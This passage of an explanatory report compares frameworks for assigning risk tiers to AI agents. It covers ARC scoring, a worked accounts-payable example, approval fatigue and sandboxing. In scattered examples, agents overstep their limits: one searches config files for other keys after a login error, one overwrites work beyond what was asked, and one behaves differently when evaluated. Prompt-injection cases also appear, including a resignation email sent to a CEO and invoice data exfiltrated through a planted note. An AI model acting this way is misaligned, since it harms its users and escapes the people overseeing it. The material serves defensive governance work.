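The decision support system shows why the highest score counts. It only advises people, and its average score is 1.42, but that average doesn't reflect the sensitivity of the medical or financial records that some systems of this type read.

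The transaction agent's score for action authority looks wrong. The table gives it a 1, the score for an agent that only reads or advises, but this agent makes purchases and payments, and the rubric gives a 3 for executing transactions. Changing the score to a 3 raises the total from 15 to 17 and the tier from medium to high. The agent's 1 for reversibility, which means "fully reversible", is also doubtful for an agent that pays people.

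Liu and colleagues call medium "arguably the lowest risk level" for a transaction agent that deals with customers, and they expect many company deployments to rate higher. But anyone who copied the tier from the table would apply weaker controls to an agent that spends money than to one that advises a doctor.

Because the types overlap, an agent's tier can depend on which type the assessor chooses. An agent that pays invoices by itself could count as a transaction agent (medium), a tool-using agent (high) or an autonomous agent (high). The coding row has a similar problem because it covers only autocomplete, the most limited of ARC's four coding deployments.

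The scores are only illustrative. A company with 50 agents could use the table to decide which ones to assess first, but the final record should contain scores for the actual system, as the paper advises.

### No score for exposure

None of the twelve dimensions records whether outsiders can write what the agent reads. Data sensitivity and data egress cover two parts of the lethal trifecta, but the third, untrusted content, is missing. For example, two agents that draft replies to support requests could have identical scores on all twelve dimensions even if one accepts requests only from logged-in staff and the other takes them from a public form, through which anyone can try to hijack it.

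Liu and colleagues plan to add "external exposure risk" in a later version. Their extension for coding assistants already lists prompt injection as an additional risk factor, but ARC uses such factors to recommend controls, not to set the tier.

Adding exposure as a thirteenth dimension would put every agent that reads public web pages in the high tier, because a single score of 3 is enough for that tier. This would include agents that have no private data and can't change anything, even though exposure is dangerous mainly when combined with access.

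It is probably better to keep the scores as they are and use Meta's Rule of Two as a second test. An agent with all three of the rule's properties should count as high risk unless it has reliable supervision. This would put the two support agents in different tiers if both could send replies without approval.

### Is one high score enough?

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method is too strict and could discourage useful products. Their example is ambient voice technology, which the British health service introduced despite its high-risk features. They say it has made clinicians much more efficient.

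They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This seems right, since lacking memory doesn't make an agent that can empty a bank account any safer. They also argue that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards, and that products that ignore governance guidelines won't survive once those guidelines become law. The last claim is a prediction, and a company can't rely on it when choosing a tier today.

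More seriously, the strict rule may put nearly every agent in the same tier. A general assistant with long-term memory scores 3 on persistence. A browser agent scores 3 on system reach because it works on other companies' websites, and a coding agent with a command line and an open network connection scores 3 on data egress. Always-on personal agents are often at L5, as are business-process agents that start and finish without a person. Agents that make payments score 3 on action authority. The rule would therefore place a typical agent from any of these six categories in the high tier.

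A company with 40 high-tier agents still has to decide which to deal with first. Counting each agent's 3s gives a rough order, since an assistant might have one for its memory while an agent that pays invoices has several. The company can also estimate how much money or data it could lose in a single failure of each agent, which the tier doesn't show.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people may interpret the scores differently. Their rule makes such differences more serious because one disputed point can move an agent from medium to high, whereas it would shift an average of twelve scores by only 0.08. Two assessors could score the agent separately and then discuss each dimension where only one of them gave a 3.

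### Scoring an accounts-payable agent

Suppose a company has an agent that starts whenever a supplier sends an email. It reads the invoice, checks it against the purchase order, pays it through the bank's online service, and answers the supplier's questions. Unlike the invoice agent profiled earlier, it needs no clerk to release the payment.

The company then makes three changes. A person must release each payment. The agent loses its connection to the bank, so it works only with the company's mailbox and accounting system. It can reply only to addresses in the supplier database, which it can't edit.

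| Dimension | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | Nobody oversaw it; now a person releases payments, but it still reads, checks and replies alone |
| Decision scope | 2 | 2 | Its decisions affect one function, paying suppliers |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | 2 | A misread invoice can lead to a wrong payment |
| Action authority | 3 | 2 | It executed payments; now it only prepares them |
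| System reach | 3 | 2 | It used the bank's service; now it uses only internal systems |
| Blast radius | 2 | 2 | A failure mainly affects the finance department |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | It keeps notes only while it handles an invoice |
| Reversibility | 2 | 2 | Staff can correct records and recover some payments, but can't recall an email |
| Control authority | 1 | 1 | It supervises no other agents |
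| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | Prices and bank details are confidential |
| Aggregation risk | 2 | 2 | Several invoices together can reveal what the company pays for a product |
| Data egress paths | 3 | 2 | It could email anyone; now it replies only to listed suppliers |
| Total | 27 | 23 | |
| Autonomy level | L5 | L4 | The agent must now wait for a person before money moves |
| Tier | High | Medium | No dimension scores 3, and the level is below L5 |

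Under ARC, the company had to remove all four 3s to change the tier. If it had added the approval step but still let the agent email anyone, the agent would have stayed in the high tier, even though the risk of a false payment would have fallen.

The autonomy score stays above 1 because a 1 is only for agents that need a person for every action, and this agent still sends replies without asking.

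Reversibility is the most debatable score. A payment to a thief may never come back, so a strict assessor might give the first version a 3. That wouldn't change its tier, but a 3 for the second version would move it back to the high tier. A 2 is reasonable for the second version because the agent only prepares payments, and a person can cancel them before they go out.

The agent's exposure has not changed. Anyone with an email address can still start it and send text to its model, and the model is as easy to fool as before. If fooled, the model can still prepare a false payment, but it can no longer send the money.

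The medium tier therefore depends on the person who releases the payments. If they approve payments by reflex, as the clerk in the earlier profile seemed to, the agent's granted autonomy is close to L5, and an assessor who entered L5 on the form would get a high tier again. *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, published by the Responsible AI Institute, which also publishes ARC, warns about the gap between the deployment a company approved and the one it is running. An assessor could check for that gap by slipping ten false invoices into a normal week and counting how many the clerk rejects.

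### Tiers based on the worst outcome

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, begins with the worst thing that could happen if a system fails or someone misuses it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four scores:

Risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system, and impact is the most harm one failure could plausibly do. If each score runs from 1 to 3, the result runs from 1 to 81.

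The accounts-payable agent might score 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 before the changes and 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 afterwards. Criticality stays at 3 because systems that control payments should score higher under this method. The score falls by more than half, while the ARC total falls by 15%. Lowering any factor from 3 to 2 cuts the score by a third, so this method does reflect partial improvements.

Multiplying the scores can also hide a high one, which ARC's rule prevents. An agent that scores 3, 3, 1 and 1 gets a 9, while one that scores 2 on all four dimensions gets a 16.

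The formula is not ready to use as published. The paper mentions a five-point scale in one place and a three-point scale in another, and it has no cut-offs for turning a result into a tier. Its example of a high-risk agent has scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but the printed result is 48. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) repeats the 48, which no four scores from 1 to 3 can produce.

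An agent's risk tier comes from a description of the worst outcome it could cause. A retailer's agent that negotiates with suppliers and places orders independently is medium risk, because managers could correct its mistakes before those mistakes ruined the company. A bank's trading agent is high risk, because it could lose millions of dollars in seconds.

By this test, the accounts-payable agent is high-risk if it can pay out the company's whole balance overnight. If the bank enforces a limit of £5,000 a day, it is probably medium-risk even without a clerk. ARC would still rate it high because it executes transactions, whatever their size. The outcome test seems more sensible here because a small cap limits the loss.

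The outcome test can also be too lenient. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a tightly sandboxed agent that sorts an inbox and drafts replies as an example of low risk, because the user would probably notice a major mistake. But the agent reads private messages alongside text from strangers, and EchoLeak required little more than that to leak data from Copilot without the user noticing. Under ARC, the same agent would be at least medium risk.

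### Tiers based on autonomy

AWS, in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, sorts agents into four scopes by what they may do and how far they act without a person. Amazon's cloud business illustrates the scopes with an agent that arranges meetings:

- Scope 1: a person asks for free times, and the agent lists them but can't change a calendar.
- Scope 2: the agent suggests a time and sends the invitation once the person approves.
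- Scope 3: a person asks for a meeting, and the agent books it without further approval.
- Scope 4: the agent sees from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a time without anyone asking.

The first version of the accounts-payable agent belongs in Scope 4, because an email starts it and nobody approves the payment. The second version fits no scope well. Like a typical Scope 2 agent, it needs approval before consequential actions, but it is started by an email instead of a person, which Scope 2 doesn't allow.

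This gap exists because permissions and independence rise together across the four scopes. AWS treats the two as separate properties, but the matrix leaves out many combinations of them. For the second version, an assessor could use the Scope 2 advice on protecting the approval step and the Scope 4 advice on monitoring an agent that starts itself.

A scope is also not a risk tier. An agent that books meeting rooms and one that pays invoices are both in Scope 4 if they act on their own initiative, although their mistakes differ greatly in severity. The matrix is better for choosing kinds of control than for deciding which agent needs attention first.

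### Classification by use

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, an agent's permissions hardly affect its classification. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. Or its use may be on the Act's own list, which includes some decisions about employment and credit.

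Paying a company's suppliers is not on that list, so neither version of the accounts-payable agent would normally be high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants would usually be high-risk, even if it could only read their CVs. The results differ from ARC's because the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company's loss of its own money to a false invoice is mostly outside that purpose.

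The intended use can be broader than a customer expects. Under the draft guidelines, a product that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This could affect general assistants and platforms for building agents.

A customer can also change the classification. If the company started using its accounts-payable agent to judge employees by their expense claims, the agent could become high-risk, and the company could take on a provider's legal duties. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding, so a company in this position needs legal advice.

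The rules for listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for products from 2 August 2028. Some duties already apply. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requirement to disclose AI interactions took effect on 2 August 2026. Both versions of the agent write to suppliers, so the company should check whether it must tell them they are dealing with an AI.

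### A method that counts exposure

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes exposure directly. It separates factors that affect the severity of harm from those that affect its likelihood. Severity depends on factors such as the sensitivity of the data, whether the agent can write as well as read, and whether people can reverse its actions. Likelihood depends on autonomy, the complexity of the task and system, and the agent's contact with outside systems, which makes prompt injection more likely.

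For the accounts-payable agent, the three changes reduce both the severity and the likelihood of harm, but the assessor would still have to record that strangers write the emails. IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that should need a person's approval, so it would favour the second version. The company would then decide whether it could tolerate the remaining risk.

The framework also recommends tracing how untrusted data could move through a system. Here, words from a supplier's email could reach the draft payment and any summary the agent writes for the clerk. An attacker might therefore influence the text the clerk uses to check the payment. The approval screen should take the supplier's name and bank details from the database, not from the agent's summary.

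The framework has no scores or tiers, so two careful assessors could reach different conclusions from the same factors. It is also voluntary, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### Tiering tasks instead of agents

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a company that automates business software, built an agent to handle the company's internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request separately rather than giving the whole agent a single tier. The scores were based on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

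| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status questions | Resolves them with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Account updates, failed connections | Finds the cause and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Live software releases, security changes | Doesn't touch them |

The accounts-payable agent could work the same way. It might answer questions about payment dates by itself, prepare payments for a person to release, and have no access to suppliers' bank details. The company would keep most of the time savings without giving the agent the most dangerous permission.

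Task tiers are safe only if software enforces them, because an instruction hidden in a routine question could otherwise make the agent attempt the most serious kind of task. The tiers need testing against misuse as well as mistakes. For example, Dayos treats a password reset as low in severity and fully reversible, but an attacker who gets the agent to reset someone else's password could copy files before anyone reverses the change.

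### Choosing and recording a tier

The methods disagree about the accounts-payable agent mainly because they measure different things.

| Method | What decides the result | Agent pays alone | A person releases payments | Counts exposure directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Highest of twelve scores, or L5 | High | Medium | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Worst plausible outcome | High, or medium with a low payment limit | Medium | No |
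| AWS | Permissions and independence | Scope 4 | Between Scopes 2 and 4 | No |
| IMDA | Judgement of severity and likelihood | Add approval for payments | Acceptable if the company can tolerate the remaining risk | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Type of product or listed use | Not normally high-risk | Not normally high-risk | No |

A company can reasonably use ARC's rubric to assign an initial tier and the Rule of Two to adjust it for exposure. It can then decide which high-tier agents to deal with first by comparing their worst outcomes. The EU classification needs its own entry because an agent can be high-risk in law and medium-risk under ARC, or the reverse.

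The record should include the individual scores and the reasons for them, as well as the tier. The Cloud Security Alliance advises this because two systems with the same overall score can have very different risks. For the second version of the accounts-payable agent, the entry might read, "Medium, because a person checks and releases each payment, the agent cannot reach the bank, and replies go only to listed suppliers. Anyone with an email address can write to the agent." Someone who later wants to remove the approval step can then see that the tier depends on it.

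## Choosing limits and deciding when to assess again

A risk tier determines how strict an agent's controls must be, but not which controls would help. Liu and colleagues assign a general set of controls to each ARC tier, such as audit logs for low, a kill switch for medium, and outside validation and continuous monitoring for high. Two high-tier agents would get much the same set even if one is dangerous because of its open logins and the other because it can pay people. The company should start by limiting whatever makes its agent dangerous, which is usually recorded in the agent's profile.

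### Limits for each category

Limiting a general assistant usually means giving it fewer connectors. Disconnecting the mailbox often helps most, since it supplies both private data and text written by strangers, but this makes the assistant much less useful to anyone whose work is mostly email. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits or turns off live web pages, images in answers, deep research, agent mode, live connectors and file downloads, and it restricts browsing to saved copies of pages. Administrators can allow chosen apps and chosen actions within them, but these exceptions could defeat the protection, because an app that can send messages can also send out private data.

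A browser agent should work in a separate session with no open logins. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent, following a malicious email, sent the user's resignation to their CEO. A logged-out agent could not have opened the mailbox, but it also could not have set up the reply, so for tasks like this OpenAI suggests logging in only to the sites the task needs. This limit tends to weaken over time as logins from old tasks build up in the session. Even a logged-out agent can do harm through public forms, for example by submitting a false police tip.

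Coding agents need a sandbox and short-lived credentials. The sandbox protects files and systems outside it, but Anthropic notes that anything requiring the network or the host machine breaks the isolation, so each exception weakens the protection. Short-lived credentials expire when the job ends, so a stolen key soon becomes useless. However, the company needs a system to issue them, and a long job may stop halfway if its key expires. Short-lived credentials also fail to limit the agent if older keys remain on the machine. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. An expired key could cause the same error, so the company should delete permanent keys before it starts using short-lived ones.

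For business-process agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central service that checks identity and permission at every request. This stops an agent from using a permission it no longer has. It also makes every action depend on that service, and the agent should stop if the service stops working.

Such checks can approve each action separately but miss that the actions together do something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send the file to the auditor. The request looks acceptable because the agent is allowed to use the email tool and write to the auditor. To catch this, the software has to track what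 went into the file. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and with one agent it cut the rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

A business-process agent also needs a named owner, because no user is watching it. The owner reads the logs, answers for mistakes and decides when to stop the agent. This takes some staff time, and the arrangement fails when the owner changes jobs or has no permission to stop the agent.

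An always-on personal agent is safer with its own email address and a shared calendar than with its owner's logins. But the owner then has to forward things to it, and may eventually get tired of this and hand over the main account.

For an agent that makes payments, a cap enforced by the bank or card provider limits the total loss, whatever the cause. Legitimate purchases above the cap will fail until someone raises it, and that person may forget to lower it again. A cap also does little to stop small unwanted purchases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Of the 34 participants who judged every action themselves, 12 let the agent add $12 of travel insurance and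 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass, both of which a $100 cap would have allowed.

### Which actions should need approval

Companies can add an approval step to any category of agent, but they often rely on it too much. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as resetting systems, deleting critical records or sending data out of the network ("network egress"). An agent should not delete logs until a person has reviewed the request. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is required.

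Some of these examples need narrowing. A browser agent sends data out every time it opens a page, so approval for all network egress would mean approving every click. A more practical list might be:

- payments, and changes to the details that determine who gets paid
- messages to people the agent has not written to before
- deletions that no backup covers
- public posts and software releases
- changes to anyone's permissions, including the agent's own
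- disclosure of private details, such as a home address

Before adopting a list like this, the assessor can count how often each action appears in a week of logs. If an action would produce dozens of requests a day, the company should narrow that entry or block the action.

### Why people approve without reading

Nearly every approval request is harmless, so a person who approves without reading is nearly always right and gets back to work sooner. After enough harmless requests, reading the next one seems pointless.

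The Claude Code experiment described earlier fits this explanation, since the paid testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. According to an earlier Anthropic article, users approved 93% of prompts, slightly below the 97% reported in August.

Developers describe much the same habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests a few serious requests would still get attention.

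Users also can't judge some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

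People who see fewer approval requests may not read them more carefully. In Yan's study, 35 participants set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18. Yet when the agent asked to do something beyond its task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for participants who judged every action. The comparison is imperfect because participants who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests.

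Participants set 114 of 140 rules to "ask" and only 16 to "never", but those 16 blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. The company should block any action the agent never needs to take, instead of asking a person each time.

### What a request should show

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

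| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined into one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

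Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The single statement may have helped further, but the study was too small to show that the last two versions differed. People took about twice as long to judge the better requests as the short description, so the better requests are practical only if a company sends few of them.

Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Results in real use could easily be worse, because half of the requests here were unsafe and each person saw only 12, so participants had little chance to get used to harmless ones. A company should therefore not rely on an approval step alone to prevent a serious loss.

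*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that having users confirm an agent's work at points during a long task, instead of only at the end, cut completion time by 13.5%. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred checking during the task.

### Leaving the routine approvals to software

If people should see only a few requests, something else has to check the rest. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before Claude Code had auto mode. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. This division of work seems sensible, as long as the model can tell which actions are sensitive.

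In a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, an early version of Anthropic's auto mode classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

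Willison points out that even in the later experiment with paid testers, the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but would rather find ways to run agents without access to the data and tools that could do harm. It seems right for a company to remove unnecessary access first, then use automated review for routine actions and have people review only the few that remain.

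An expiry date on each saved approval would make someone decide whether the agent still needs it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 systems and found that permissions configured in advance tend only to expand. In Claude Code, the share of command-line users who had written their own rule for running commands without an approval prompt grew by about five percentage points every five weeks.

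### Stop controls and sandboxes at the end of 2025

Limits that depend on the vendor are not always available. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 20 had a documented way to stop the agent and nine had a documented sandbox. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four autonomous products: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Nine products had no documented guardrails. Twelve products gave users either no usage monitoring or only a notice when they reached a limit.

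Some of the products may have had undocumented controls or added controls since, so an assessor should ask the vendor which controls exist and then test them.

If there is no stop button, the company can withdraw the agent's credentials. It should test this before an emergency, because if the agent shares a service account with other programs, withdrawing the credentials will stop those programs too. The test should include a task in progress and one waiting in a queue, since the agent might resume both when it regains access.

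### The advice of six national agencies

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies organise their recommendations by stage. The table lists those most useful to an assessor, and the last column gives suggested ways to check them.

| Stage | Main recommendations | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Give each agent its own identity and keys; prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones | A register of agents that matches the ones actually running |
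| Development | Test with different tools and levels of autonomy; allow only approved tools; keep a way to return to an earlier version | Results for the finished agent, and proof that someone has tried the return |
| Deployment | Begin with little access and extend it in stages; name who owns the risk; make the agent stop and ask when uncertain; keep it from editing logs | The owner's name, and the conditions for giving more access |
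| Operation | Check permission at every request; record tool use and permission changes; limit how fast the agent can act; require approval for high-impact actions | A week of logs, with the approval rate |

The agencies' rule is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The obvious objection is that companies have already gone further. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of respondents from 1,993 companies, 62% of whom said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That doesn't show what the agents were doing, but most of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieved confidential data. The agencies acknowledge at the start of their guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They also recommend controls for "high stakes actions", and an organisation that followed the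 rule would hardly need those controls.

The agencies give several reasons for the rule. Methods for testing agents are immature, can give different results after small changes in wording, and cover only part of what happens in real use. The agencies conclude that these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when someone is evaluating them, and errors from one faulty component can spread through everything connected to it. Until methods and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to expect surprises and to value reversibility and containment above efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since the organisation might be able to simplify or drop the process instead.

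These reasons are strongest when safety depends on how the model behaves, and weaker when software, such as a bank's payment cap, limits the damage whatever the model does. The rule is also hard to apply literally, because if "low-risk" meant ARC's low tier, the rule would exclude almost every agent, including the accounts-payable agent after its improvements. It works better as a default that can be overridden only by a written exception. The exception should name the sensitive task, the person who accepted the risk, and the limit that would still hold if the model did the worst thing it could.

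### When to assess again

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an ARC assessment is a snapshot, and they advise repeating it after any change in an agent's capabilities, tools, integrations, data access or deployment. These changes usually leave a record, though often not where an assessor would normally look.

| Event | What it can change | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| New connector or tool | Access and exposure; it may complete the Rule of Two's three properties | The administrator's list of connected apps, and the log of permission grants |
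| New model | Resistance to attack, and how the agent interprets the same instructions | The model name in each run's log, and the vendor's release notes |
| New trigger | Who can start the agent, and whether anyone is watching | Trigger settings, and runs that no user requested |
| Approvals removed | Autonomy | The history of permission settings, and consequential actions with no matching approval |
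| A second agent relies on its output | How far one error can spread | Access logs for the files and records the agent writes |
| New kind of work | Data, exposure and possibly legal classification | A monthly sample of real requests |

Adding a second agent is the easiest change to miss, because the first agent's settings stay the same. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents gradually came to trust the compromised one. The team that adds the second agent should have to list that agent's sources of information and notify the owner of each.

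Vendors can cause these events without the customer doing anything. In October, for example, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team users, as it already was in Claude Code. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. Administrators can lock the default mode in Claude Code themselves, so that it changes only when they decide. For other changes, somebody has to read the vendor's notices and know which assessments the changes affect.

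Some events require only a partial reassessment. A new connector mainly affects the entries for access and exposure, while a new model mostly calls for new attack tests. The assessor should update the affected entries, then check whether the tier and limits still make sense. Every assessment should also have an expiry date, perhaps six months away for a high-tier agent, in case something is missing from the records.

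### Where to start

A company that can't set every limit at once could begin with these.

| Category | First limit to set | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Only the connectors the job needs | A connector is on and nobody knows who needs it |
| Browser agent | A separate session with no open logins | An important site opens without asking for a password |
| Coding agent | A sandbox, with keys that expire | A permanent key turns up on the machine, or sessions run outside the sandbox |
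| Business-process agent | A permission check on every action, and a named owner | An action succeeds after someone has withdrawn the permission, or the owner has left |
| Always-on personal agent | Its own accounts instead of the owner's | It can open the owner's main mailbox |
| Agent that makes payments | A total cap enforced by the bank or card provider | A test purchase above the cap goes through |
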